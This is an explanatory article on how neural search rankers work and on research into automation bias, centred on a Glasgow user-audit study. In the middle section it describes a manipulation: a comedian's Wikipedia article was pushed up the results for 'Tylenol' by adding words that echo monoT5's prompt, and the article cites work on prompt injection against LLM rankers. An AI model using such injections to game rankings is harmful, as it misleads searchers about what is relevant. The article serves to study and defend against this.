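# Why trust in a fluent AI ranker can reduce users' scrutiny and let manipulated results go unnoticed

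## What is an AI ranker, and what does trusting one involve?

An AI ranker is a neural network or language model that orders documents by their estimated relevance to a query. Search engines use rankers to arrange their results, and search assistants use them to pick the sources behind a written answer. Rankers use meaning as well as matching words, so their output usually looks sensible at a glance. People who get used to this may check the results less, which makes tampering easier to miss. Users who do check can still miss a tampered result, either because they misjudge it or because nothing on the page looks wrong. The reason they missed it is important for user audits, in which the people who use a system, rather than specialists, look for its faults.

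### From a query to a page of results

Search collections often hold millions of documents, and running a large neural network over every one for every query would take far too long. Most systems therefore work in stages. A fast method retrieves some candidates, often a hundred or a thousand. A slower, more accurate model then reorders them, a step called reranking, and the user sees the top few. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) built a small version of such a system for workshops in Glasgow. A keyword method retrieved 100 articles from a snapshot of Wikipedia, an AI ranker reordered them, and participants saw the top ten.

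Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) explain in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* that a results page typically shows each document's title, some metadata, a link and a snippet, which is a short extract often chosen because it contains the query's words. A user who reads only this page judges each document by a few lines, most of them written by the document's own author.

### Matching words: BM25

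The fast first stage is commonly a lexical ranker, which scores documents by the query words they contain. BM25, which dates from the 1990s, is the standard example. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), a paper on looking up the items on shop receipts, gives the version in the open-source search library Lucene:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q \cap d}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

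- $q$ is the query and $d$ a document. The sum runs over every word $t$ that occurs in both.
- $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_t$ the number that contain the word $t$. The logarithm gives rare words more weight than common ones.
- $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document.
- $|d|$ is the document's length in words and $L$ the average length in the collection.
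- $k_1$ controls how fast repetition stops paying off, and $b$ how heavily the formula penalises long documents. The receipts paper sets them to 1.2 and 0.75.

With $k_1$ at 1.2, a word can contribute at most 2.2 times its rarity weight, however often a page repeats it. The formula's main weakness is that a document sharing no word with the query scores zero, however relevant it is. Lin and colleagues give the example of a search for a "tragic love story", which matches nothing in a text about "star-crossed lovers".

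### Judging query and document together: monoT5

A neural reranker can get round this. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, introduced the one that Rezk and colleagues later used, now known as monoT5. It starts from T5, a language model that turns one text into another. The input is a single string: the query, then the document, then the word "Relevant:". Nogueira and colleagues trained the model to continue that string with "true" for a relevant document and "false" for an irrelevant one. At search time the system does not need the output word, only the model's raw scores for the two candidates, $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$, which it converts into a probability:

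$$P(\text{true})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

It does this for each candidate separately and sorts them by the result.

"True" here means only "relevant". Nogueira and colleagues also retrained the model to output "apple" for relevant passages and "orange" for the rest. With the full training data, it ranked about as well as before (0.358 against 0.355, where 1 is perfect). So a document's high score doesn't indicate that it is accurate or honest.

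This example uses a collection of three ten-word documents and the query "cold remedy". The BM25 scores come from the formula. The probabilities are invented but realistic for a good neural reranker.

| Document | BM25 score | P(true) |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Cold brew, cold milk, cold foam: your remedy for summer." | 1.21 | 0.05 |
| B. "Rest, fluids and honey can ease symptoms of a cold." | 0.47 | 0.95 |
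| C. "A remedy for breach of contract is a legal remedy." | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Because the documents are equally long, the length correction has no effect. "Cold" and "remedy" each occur in two of the three documents, so both have a rarity weight of ln(1 + 1.5/2.5), or 0.47. One occurrence multiplies that weight by 1, two by 1.375 and three by 1.57. Document A therefore scores 0.47 × 1.57 for "cold" plus 0.47 for "remedy", for a total of 1.21. BM25 ranks the coffee advertisement first, contract law second and the only useful page last. If the neural reranker gives document B raw scores of 3 for "true" and 0 for "false", the formula turns these into 0.95, and B moves to the top.

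The reranker can only reorder what the first stage hands over. A page headed "How to soothe a blocked nose", containing neither query word, would score zero under BM25 and never reach it. (Some systems retrieve by comparing numerical representations of meaning, which eases the problem.)

Neural rerankers also do better than keyword matching on real queries, so users who find that AI ranking gives better results are, on average, right. Nogueira and colleagues tested rerankers on a large set of questions from Microsoft's Bing. They scored each ranking by the position of its first relevant passage, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, with zero beyond tenth. BM25 averaged 0.184, and reranking its candidates with the larger monoT5 models raised the average to about 0.38. Google and Microsoft had already announced in 2019 that they were using related models in search.

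The monoT5 model takes about a page of text at a time, so for longer documents Nogueira and colleagues scored overlapping stretches of ten sentences and kept the highest score. This matters for tampering because a single well-matched passage can raise the whole document's rank.

### Ranking whole lists and writing answers

MonoT5 scores each document separately. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) describes a shift since then towards listwise methods, which compare documents with one another. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), the researchers numbered the passages and asked a language model to list the numbers in order of relevance. The model could not handle 100 passages at once, so they gave it 20 at a time, starting from the bottom: passages 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on to the top. These overlapping groups let a relevant passage from far down move up the list. The method produces an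 order but no relevance scores, so nobody can check afterwards how close a decision was.

Later designs get the ranking from the model in other ways. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed the model all the candidates and asked for the best and the worst. They then removed those two and asked again, ordering 100 passages in 50 rounds. *Re³Rank* (2026) takes relevance from the model's internal attention, on the view that writing out an order can distort the model's judgment.

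AI rankers vary a lot in quality. Li and colleagues scored the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant passages higher. The BM25 ranking scored 0.493. Their best combination, which used the largest of nine models to choose among three passages at a time, raised the score to 0.733. The smallest model, using the best-and-worst method, lowered it to 0.401. A user who sees "AI-powered" on a search page cannot tell which of these rankers it uses.

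A search assistant also produces an answer from the passages it ranks. In an older form that Lin and colleagues describe, a "retriever" ranks passages and a "reader" extracts the phrase that answers the question. In current assistants, a language model uses the top-ranked passages to write an answer, usually with links. The ranking still determines which sources can shape the answer, but the user no longer sees a ranked list. Someone asking about a cold remedy gets a paragraph on rest and honey, with no indication of which sources ranked lower or why.

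"Fluent" is commonly used to describe the output of both kinds of system, but with different meanings. Rezk and colleagues apply it to the results from monoT5, which writes no prose. They mean that the results in the list fit together, such as ten pages that are all plausibly about colds. A written answer is fluent in the everyday sense that it reads well. Both kinds of output are easy to take in, whether or not they are correct, but they probably conceal a bad source to different degrees. In a list, the bad source is still a separate item with its own title, while a written answer can present that source's claims in the same style as everything else.

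### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Most of the vocabulary for describing users' trust in a ranker comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. They count any technology that actively selects data as automation and list information retrieval as an example, so their work covers rankers.

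Reliance means acting on the output, for instance by taking the top result or repeating the answer to someone else. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it. Lee and See mention an operator who trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on. Search users also sometimes act on an answer they doubt because nothing better is available.

Another widely used definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Someone may think equally well of a search assistant when asking for a film's release date and for a child's dose of paracetamol, but open the source only for the dose because the risk seems greater. The attitude definition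 is more useful for studying rankers because it leaves behaviour to be measured separately, and a questionnaire about trust cannot show whether anyone opened a source.

Scrutiny is any effort to test an output, such as reading a result closely, opening its source, or consulting another source. After scrutinizing an output, a user can still rely on it, and often should. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance a "misuse" of automation and attribute monitoring failures and biased decisions to it.

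Those two correspond roughly to complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring a system less than its possible failures warrant, as when a searcher skims ten results because the last fifty searches went well. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground, without the crew intervening. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself, as when a searcher believes a claim because it came first. The two overlap in practice, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, proposed a single model for both. It also found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they often do during searches.

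### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking other information, or despite contrary information.

Skitka's experiment gave participants a chance to make both kinds of error. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events, but it failed to announce six. These students missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without an aid missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right,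 but they still followed the aid 3.92 times on average. Over all 100 events, though, the group with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

In search, an omission error might occur when someone looks up a medicine, the ranker puts a recent safety warning in fortieth place, and the person concludes that there is no warning. Nothing on the results page would reveal the mistake. A commission error might occur when the assistant states the wrong dose and the person takes it, even though the correct dose is printed on the packet in their hand. They could have caught that mistake immediately by reading the packet.

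### Manipulation and accident

Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate change to content or to a system to make an output serve the manipulator. BM25 ranked the coffee advertisement first without any manipulation, because the page was about coffee and the formula counted words. If the café had added "remedy" to its page to attract people with colds, the list might have looked exactly the same. Manipulation is also hard to separate from ordinary optimization, since publishers routinely adjust legitimate pages to rank well.

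Even when a manipulated result looks identical to an accidental error, the cause matters because only a manipulator can adapt. A ranker's ordinary mistakes occur wherever its method is weak, and many look odd enough for users to notice. A manipulator can choose the query, try different wordings, and stop when the page ranks high and reads naturally. Pushing a page up this way invites errors of commission, while pushing one down invites errors of omission and leaves the user no suspicious result to examine.

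## What happened when people audited a manipulated AI ranking?

In November and December 2025, Rezk and colleagues ran three workshops at the University of Glasgow to see what ordinary users notice and miss when they examine a search engine. In the last task of each workshop, the researchers put a manipulated result into the list without warning. The 21 participants largely accepted the list until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look harder. Rezk and colleagues conclude that people stopped examining the AI ranker's output closely because it had done well earlier in the session and they trusted it. That may be right, but every participant had done the earlier tasks before seeing the manipulated list, so several other explanations are possible.

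### Three workshops, four tasks

The researchers advertised on campus, received 32 applications and chose people with a range of ages, occupations and reasons for coming. Seventeen of the 21 participants were under 35. The participants included students, a software engineer, a university lecturer, a retired educator and a service designer. Applicants didn't need to know anything about AI but had to express an interest in it. Participants came in groups of four, nine and eight, stayed for two and a half hours and received £40 each.

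The workshops were participatory audits, meaning that participants judged the system by standards they had set themselves. The facilitators began with some practice. They took each group through a check of TikTok against the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain in plain language how their recommendations work. Next came a live Wikipedia search for "chemist". Participants scrolled through the first 50 to 100 results and discussed whether anything was missing. The results mixed scientists with pharmacies, and the biographies among them showed little variety in gender or ethnicity. Then everyone wrote down what mattered to them in search results. Relevance was the most common theme, with 22 mentions, ahead of freedom from bias with 15 and accuracy with 12. (The instructions had offered all three as examples.)

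After that, participants turned to the researchers' own Wikipedia search engine. All three groups did the same four tasks in the same order.

| Task | Query | Ranker | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "famous doctor" | BM25 | Top ten results |
| 2 | "famous doctor" | monoT5 | Top ten results |
| 3 | "famous doctor" | Either, with a switch between them | Results with extra details about each article, filters and an "auto-fairness" option |
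| 4 | "Tylenol" | monoT5 | Top five results, one of them manipulated |

The protocol allowed an hour for all four tasks. In each, participants ran the query, wrote notes and discussed what they found.

### How opinion of the ranker rose

The researchers chose the query "famous doctor" because BM25 handles it badly. Few of the pages that contain those words are biographies of famous doctors. The study's first author judged the top 100 results for relevance by hand. The team then scored both rankings by NDCG, which adds up the relevance of the results, giving less credit to those lower down, and divides that sum by the total for the best possible order. BM25 scored 0.09 and monoT5 scored 1, the maximum.

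Rezk and colleagues do not state how far down the list these figures go. If they cover the top ten, and each article counted simply as relevant or not, a results page with a single relevant article in fourth or fifth place would score about 0.09. The perfect score probably also covers only the top of the list, because monoT5 scored 0.88 on a second measure, mean average precision.

Participants noticed the difference. One complained that with BM25 "only the literal meaning of 'famous' is considered", and another did not expect technology to know exactly what they meant. They mostly attributed the bad results to the limits of a mechanical process and saw nothing deceptive in them. In the second task, a participant in the first workshop found monoT5 more suitable because it gave "a list of mostly people", and someone in the third workshop thought it "more like the common understanding of the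 world". The recordings and notes contain 19 remarks about how well the ranker handled meaning.

People had faulted BM25 for returning the wrong pages. Their criticisms of monoT5 were instead about who was on the list, who was missing, and how the system measured fame. According to Rezk and colleagues, these complaints did not lead anyone to question the ranking method itself.

The comparison favored monoT5, however. On "Tylenol", an easy query for keyword matching, BM25 scored 0.80 and monoT5 scored 0.93, but participants never saw BM25's results for it. They knew BM25 only from a query that the researchers had chosen to make it fail. The third task may have favored monoT5 further, because its switch labeled the two rankers "Generic Keyword Search" and "AI-Powered Ranking". The researchers chose these labels to make the rankers easier to understand, but someone who had seen neither ranker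 could guess from the names which was supposed to be better.

### A comedian among the painkillers

Tylenol is an American brand of paracetamol. Rezk and colleagues expected participants to have a clear idea of what a search for it should return, so that anything else would stand out. They altered one article in their own copy of Wikipedia, a biography of the American comedian Helen Keaney, by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and snippet. The article normally ranked 17th for this query, but rose into the top five after the change. One participant recorded it as fifth.

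Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* that words in a document that echo monoT5's instructions can raise the document's score, because monoT5 reads the query, the document and the instructions as one continuous text. BM25 takes no instructions, and they found that adding words from outside the query never raised a document's BM25 score. But the query was "Tylenol", so at least part of the manipulation could also have worked on a lexical ranker. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found many current language-model rankers vulnerable to manipulated documents, with larger ones generally more vulnerable.

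The facilitators told participants to read the snippets of all five results carefully and write down what they noticed. The protocol also had them ask whether the results were as expected for a pharmaceutical product and whether any were surprising or out of place. At first, participants accepted the list. One in the third workshop wrote that "these results seem quite relevant" and liked the mix of a definition of Tylenol with related things.

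Participants in all three workshops expressed doubts only after the facilitators had repeatedly asked them to look more closely at individual results. In the first workshop, someone wanted to know why the article was ranked where it was. In the second, a participant thought the snippet read strangely, noticed that it named Tylenol several times, twice within one list of brands, and wondered whether the AI had hallucinated it. In the third, a participant suspected a publicity stunt by Keaney.

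The participants did eventually notice that something was wrong, although Rezk and colleagues describe the manipulation as undetected. They had more trouble working out the cause. Hallucination could not explain it, because a hallucination is text that a language model makes up, and monoT5 writes no text. The publicity-stunt theory was right about deliberate tampering but wrong about who was responsible. Reporting either explanation would have sent an investigator in the wrong direction, though it would at least have pointed them to the right article.

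Rezk and colleagues use the term "convincing wrongness" for a pattern in which a neural ranking looks coherent enough that users miss a distortion in it unless someone explicitly tells them to scrutinise the results. The distortion in this case was fairly mild. Four of the five results were presumably fine, and they made the fifth look normal. The fifth was a real article about a real person, but it was ranked in the wrong place and had a few extra words.

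After the facilitators revealed the manipulation, participants began discussing the ranker's weakness. One wrote, "I thought AI would be wiser", but added that it was unfair to expect a machine to think like a person. Another concluded that AI is "not as sophisticated as we think". Others focused more on the ethics of pushing an article up a ranking this way.

### The faults that participants did find

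The same people were good at spotting other problems. The monoT5 results for "famous doctor" had a perfect relevance score, but participants immediately noticed that they were mostly about European men. One wrote, "All dead? All men?" The relevance score could not have detected this because it counts a biography as relevant whoever its subject is. Participants also argued that someone who keeps getting Western sources across searches ends up with a lopsided picture of the world, even if each list is defensible.

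Participants were also curious about how the system worked. They commented on where the articles came from 18 times and asked for more control over the ranking 20 times. The filters in the third task did not satisfy them, and one participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". If the collection holds few biographies of women, a filter on the results page can only reorder those few.

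At the end of each workshop, the group listed the effects that search engines can have on people and society. Rezk and colleagues sorted the concerns from all three workshops into four categories.

| Category | Examples of participants' concerns |
|---|---|
| Epistemic (what people come to believe) | Misinformation, confirmation bias, misplaced trust, the effort of judging credibility |
| Representational (who appears) | Missing minority perspectives, results that are all alike |
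| Infrastructural (how the system works and who runs it) | Unknown sources, no way to contest a ranking, openness to manipulation, a few powerful providers |
| Downstream social (what follows in society) | Political polarisation, stereotypes, unfair advantage for content optimised for AI |

Much of this taxonomy clearly came from the participants' own reasoning, as Rezk and colleagues present it, but the facilitators also influenced it. They opened the final exercise with an example of cause and effect, in which inserted keywords can influence an AI ranker and so push a manipulated article up. The groups had also just watched a demonstration of this. Otherwise, openness to manipulation might not have made the list. The "chemist" search at the start and the fairness option in the third task also encouraged the participants' interest in diversity.

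### Was trust the reason?

Rezk and colleagues conclude that monoT5's earlier success built up trust, and that this trust reduced scrutiny in the final task. Their evidence for the growth in trust is what people said about the ranker, which did become more favourable, but they report no questionnaire about trust, before or after. Their evidence for reduced scrutiny is notes and discussion, which show what people chose to mention but not how long anyone spent on the fifth snippet. To link the two, they would have needed a comparison, such as a group that began with the Tylenol task or one that saw a manipulated list from BM25, but they had neither.

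It isn't obvious how the BM25 group would have done. If trust makes manipulation harder to notice, people who distrust the ranker should catch more of it. But participants had already put BM25's odd results down to poor ranking, so they might have dismissed a comedian in a search for painkillers as another mistake. She might even have been easier to spot in monoT5's list, where the other results made sense.

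Some participants talked about trust directly. One explained that when AI gives people something, "we take it as truth". But Rezk and colleagues note that the broader worries about relying on neural systems came mostly after the reveal, when the facilitators were asking whether people would have expected such a ranker to be more robust and whether the task had challenged their assumptions. Those questions could easily have suggested trust as an explanation to people who had just missed the manipulation. The remark is also about AI in general, so the participant may have held that belief before the workshop. Even if trust caused the miss, it may not have built up as participants read two good pages of results.

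It is also not known how many people missed the manipulation. Rezk and colleagues counted 18 remarks and notes under the theme "undetected manipulation and misplaced trust". One person could have supplied several, so the figure does not mean that 18 of the 21 participants missed it. The lead author did the initial coding and discussed it with the other researchers, which is normal for qualitative work of this sort. Such work aims to map what people think, not to measure how many think it. No group looked at an unmanipulated Tylenol list, and repeated prompting might have led people to suspect that too.

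#### What else could explain it

The article was connected to the query because Keaney has appeared in commercials for Tylenol. The researchers did not add the biography's mention of the brand, which is presumably why the article originally ranked 17th. A participant who saw that the comedian had advertised the product and moved on was making a reasonable judgment about relevance. Tylenol is also less familiar in Glasgow than in the United States, because British pharmacies sell paracetamol under other names. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge that the queries may not have matched what participants knew, which could have made relevance harder to assess.

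By the fourth task, people had also had plenty of practice at checking who was on the list. They had discussed missing groups in the "chemist" results, then looked at three versions of "famous doctor", the last with a fairness control. Repeated words in a snippet are a different kind of fault, and nothing earlier in the session had involved one. Rezk and colleagues partly accept this explanation. They write of systems that have earned trust "or otherwise conditioned users" to look for certain problems and overlook others. Such conditioning doesn't require any trust in the ranker.

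People can miss out-of-place text even when no AI is involved. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians twelve minutes to describe any abnormalities in four written radiology reports, one of which contained a sentence that did not belong. For half the physicians, the sentence was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. Only 21.7% of the others noticed theirs, a normal eye examination in the middle of a passage about bones. A snippet full of the word "Tylenol" is harder to notice in a search for Tylenol for the same reason, because it sounds like the text around it. People in a pilot test readily found the inserted text when the researchers asked them to look for it, much as the Glasgow groups did after prompting.

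Kates and colleagues attribute the misses to inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view because attention is on another task. The label may not fit the workshops. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) limit the term to cases where the object is entirely unexpected, the main task doesn't require people to find it, and the researchers measure noticing directly. In Glasgow, the task was to look for odd results, and silence in a discussion doesn't prove that someone saw nothing. Kates and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own figures, since a physician could have noticed the stray sentence without writing it down.

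The order in which people see things also affects how they rate them. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) had paid assessors rate web pages for 400 Bing queries as bad, good or perfect. One group rated a page on its own, and two others rated the same page just after a different one for the same query. If the earlier page was good or perfect, assessors tended to give a relevant page that followed the same label. If the earlier page was bad, they became less likely to call the next one bad. Both effects could have occurred in the workshops. Participants saw BM25's poor list just before monoT5's, which may have made the second list look better. In the final task, a reader going down the page would probably have seen four sensible results before the comedian. The effect doesn't depend on any belief about the ranker, though the comparison is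 loose because these assessors labelled single pages, while the workshop groups discussed a short list.

Tiredness is another possible explanation. Participants saw the manipulated list in the last of four tasks. Each task had its own notes and discussion, and three of the four used the same query. Rezk and colleagues list time pressure among the study's limits, along with uneven group sizes, participants' brief introduction to auditing and the decision to recruit only users, but they do not mention the fixed order of the tasks.

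Participants may also have trusted Wikipedia and assumed that a careless volunteer editor had written the clumsy snippet, though some did ask where the articles came from. Group discussion could have mattered as well. If the first person to speak calls the results relevant, the others have a reason to keep a vague doubt to themselves. Because people in the same room heard each other's opinions, the study offers something closer to three independent observations than to 21.

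#### What counts in the finding's favour

The result is more surprising than these objections suggest because participants knew they were auditing. They had spent the session criticising search engines and had already found real faults in this one. In the final task, the researchers showed them only five results, partly to make the manipulated one easier to detect, and the facilitators had told them to read every snippet. People who search at home have no such instructions, see longer lists and have other things to do. If a manipulated article can go unnoticed even briefly in a workshop like this, telling users that they are auditing does not guarantee that they will find what is wrong, whichever explanation of the miss is correct.

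The prompting also showed that the manipulation could be detected from the screen alone, since a participant in the second workshop described the snippet's repeated brand name and odd wording. It is much less clear whether people at first failed to look or looked and misjudged. The participant who praised a "good mix" of results had probably read the list and thought it fine, but others may have skimmed. Someone who never reached the fifth snippet would have left that part of the screenshot blank, and so would someone who read it and decided that a comedian who advertises Tylenol was close enough.

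## Do people check automation less once they trust it?

The Glasgow workshops had no comparison group, so they could not show whether trust in the ranker had reduced anyone's scrutiny. Automation researchers have run such comparisons since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated flight tasks, and have found that people monitor a reliable system less well, at least when they have other work to do. The role of trust is less certain. Reported trust rises as monitoring gets worse, but the experiments described here varied how well the system worked and did not vary trust directly.

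### Monitoring a system that monitors the aircraft

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh presented what they call the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

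The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the other group.

Good performance cannot fully explain why people checked less, because the constant condition included a routine with low reliability. Consistent reliability seems to matter too, perhaps because a routine whose reliability changes every ten minutes keeps giving people a reason to check it.

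When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability, so the failures were easy enough to see. This result also fits poorly with the idea that trust alone reduces checking, because people with nothing else to do presumably had the same grounds for trusting the routine, yet they kept watching it.

Later experiments suggest the level of reliability also matters. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots on a similar flight simulation after 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation. High, constant reliability increased complacency. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew by hand while watching several aircraft displays for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. Monitoring also got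 worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worse for more demanding displays.

Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. The test resembles a searcher meeting one manipulated page after months of good results. The measure is blunt, since each participant either catches the failure or misses it.

However, higher reliability makes failures rarer as well as changing people's opinion of a system. People tend to miss rare events whenever they monitor something for a long time, with or without automation. Rarer failures also give people less practice at recognising them. Some of the decline in monitoring might therefore have occurred even among people who did not trust the system at all.

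### With an aid and without one

A more direct approach is to give one group an automated aid and the other none. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) presents a flight-simulator experiment that did this, which Skitka's report to NASA describes in detail. People without the aid outperformed people with it on the six events that the aid failed to announce. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided group averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided group 71.85.

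The two comparisons use different scoring. Skitka counted an unannounced event as missed only if the participant did nothing, so pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing it. On the 88 ordinary events, only the right button counted. This probably partly explains why the unaided students look almost perfect in one comparison and fairly careless in the other.

Errors of commission were widespread. Only one participant in the aided group never followed the aid's wrong advice, and 23.1% followed it on all six occasions. These errors had no comparison group, because participants without the aid had no aid advice to follow. The figures therefore measure how often people accepted bad advice from this aid, but not whether they would have accepted it as readily from a person.

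The two groups rated the session as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard, so a questionnaire about effort would not have revealed the difference in monitoring. The aided group also did no better at the joystick task, which needed the most constant attention, so the aid had not freed up enough attention to improve their flying.

### How trust forms, and when it fits the system

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in automation.

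- Performance is what the system does, including how reliable and predictable it has been so far.
- Process is how the system works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended.

A run of good results gives users information about an AI ranker's performance. Its process is how it works, such as monoT5 scoring relevance and ignoring accuracy, and its purpose is what it is for, such as whether a company arranges its results to inform people or to sell things. Most searchers know little beyond performance. Participants in Glasgow had seen monoT5 handle "famous doctor" well, but they could not infer from that how it would treat a page written to fool it. They would have learned more about that risk from a fact about process, such as that the model reads a document and its own instructions as one continuous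 text.

Lee and See argue that trust depends on analogy and feeling as well as reasoning. For example, someone may trust a new product because of its maker's reputation, and feeling can influence a judgment before the person has examined any evidence. A label such as "AI-Powered Ranking" could therefore raise or lower trust before the first search.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to overreliance, and too little leads people to give up useful help. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. They also say trust should be specific, differing between a system's functions and changing when the system does. A searcher whose trust is specific might rely on a ranker for film times but still check its results on drug interactions.

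By this standard, the students in Skitka's experiment did not trust their aid too much. The aid announced 94% of events and its instructions were 94% accurate, but the aided group afterwards estimated these figures at about 81% and 82%. If they thought the aid missed nearly one event in five, they had good reason to watch the gauges, yet they still missed many of the events it failed to announce. Perhaps they had trusted it more during the flights, since the questionnaire came at the end. But people may also fail to watch a system even when they have a fairly low opinion of it.

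### Attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain how that can happen. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention among them, and manual tasks keep demanding it. In Skitka's simulator, for instance, the target drifted away as soon as the participant stopped steering. An automated task makes no such demand while the automation is working, so attention moves to the manual work. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequence, and the habit gets stronger. (Whether this is a mistake is a separate question, because attention spent on a reliable system has to come from somewhere.)

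This account fits the 1993 experiment well. People neglected the automated task when they also had manual tasks to do, but watched it closely when it was their only task. Trust still affects where people direct their attention, as do workload and the system's behaviour.

Divided attention also helps explain why experts are affected. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which also occurred in teams. Expertise helps people interpret what they look at, but experts doing several tasks at once still have to divide their attention. They have also usually seen the system work many more times than novices have.

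Parasuraman and Manzey discuss a study that measured where air traffic controllers looked while using an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. This is better evidence about checking than a count of errors, because it measures checking directly. However, it only compares controllers who happened to differ in how often they looked.

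People can look at a signal without taking it in, though. The review also describes people who called up all the readings they needed to see that an aid's diagnosis was wrong, then followed it anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to inattentional blindness, which is how Kates and colleagues explained why physicians read past a stray sentence in a radiology report. A person may look at a reading while their attention is elsewhere, or may expect it to agree with the aid and take in only enough to confirm that. Someone searching for "Tylenol" could read every word of a snippet and retain only that it was about Tylenol, and an eye tracker would still record that as a check.

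### Newer experiments with AI

The classic experiments used simple alarms and advisory messages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome. One of their main examples is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on the crowdwork site Prolific. The researchers asked each person to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They had written the figures themselves to control the errors. The table from the company's report appeared on the same screen.

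#### A good start made no difference

Beck and colleagues tested whether early success makes people stop checking. Half the participants first saw three correct figures, and the other half first saw three wrong ones. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of which were wrong. If early success makes people stop checking, the group that started with correct figures should have accepted more of the four errors, but the researchers found no meaningful difference between the groups on any measure.

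Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples could not change, or may have judged each figure afresh. The manipulation may also have been weak. Participants presumably had to catch the early errors themselves before they could think less of the AI, and many errors in this task were hard to catch. Even so, the result is an exception to the claim by Bengio and colleagues that early interactions strongly influence later behaviour. (They cite other research for that claim. Beck and colleagues themselves mention an earlier study in which people relied on a system more after seeing its strengths before its weaknesses.)

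#### The effort of objecting

Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. Bengio and colleagues report that these participants rejected fewer figures than the others and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, although the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work apparently made people more reluctant to object but no worse at telling right from wrong, though counting only missed errors would have suggested that their judgment had declined.

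Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but they were no more accurate than the other half.

#### Attitudes to AI

A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors than those with more favourable attitudes. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. The pattern held after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions.

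This correlation doesn't establish that trust reduces checking, because the researchers did not assign anyone an attitude. Sceptical people may be more careful readers, whatever produced the text. The survey also covered attitudes to AI and automation in general, while trust in Lee and See's sense concerns a particular system. Still, the correlation suggests that an audit that recruits people for their interest in AI, as the Glasgow workshops did, may get different results from one that recruits sceptics.

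#### What people missed

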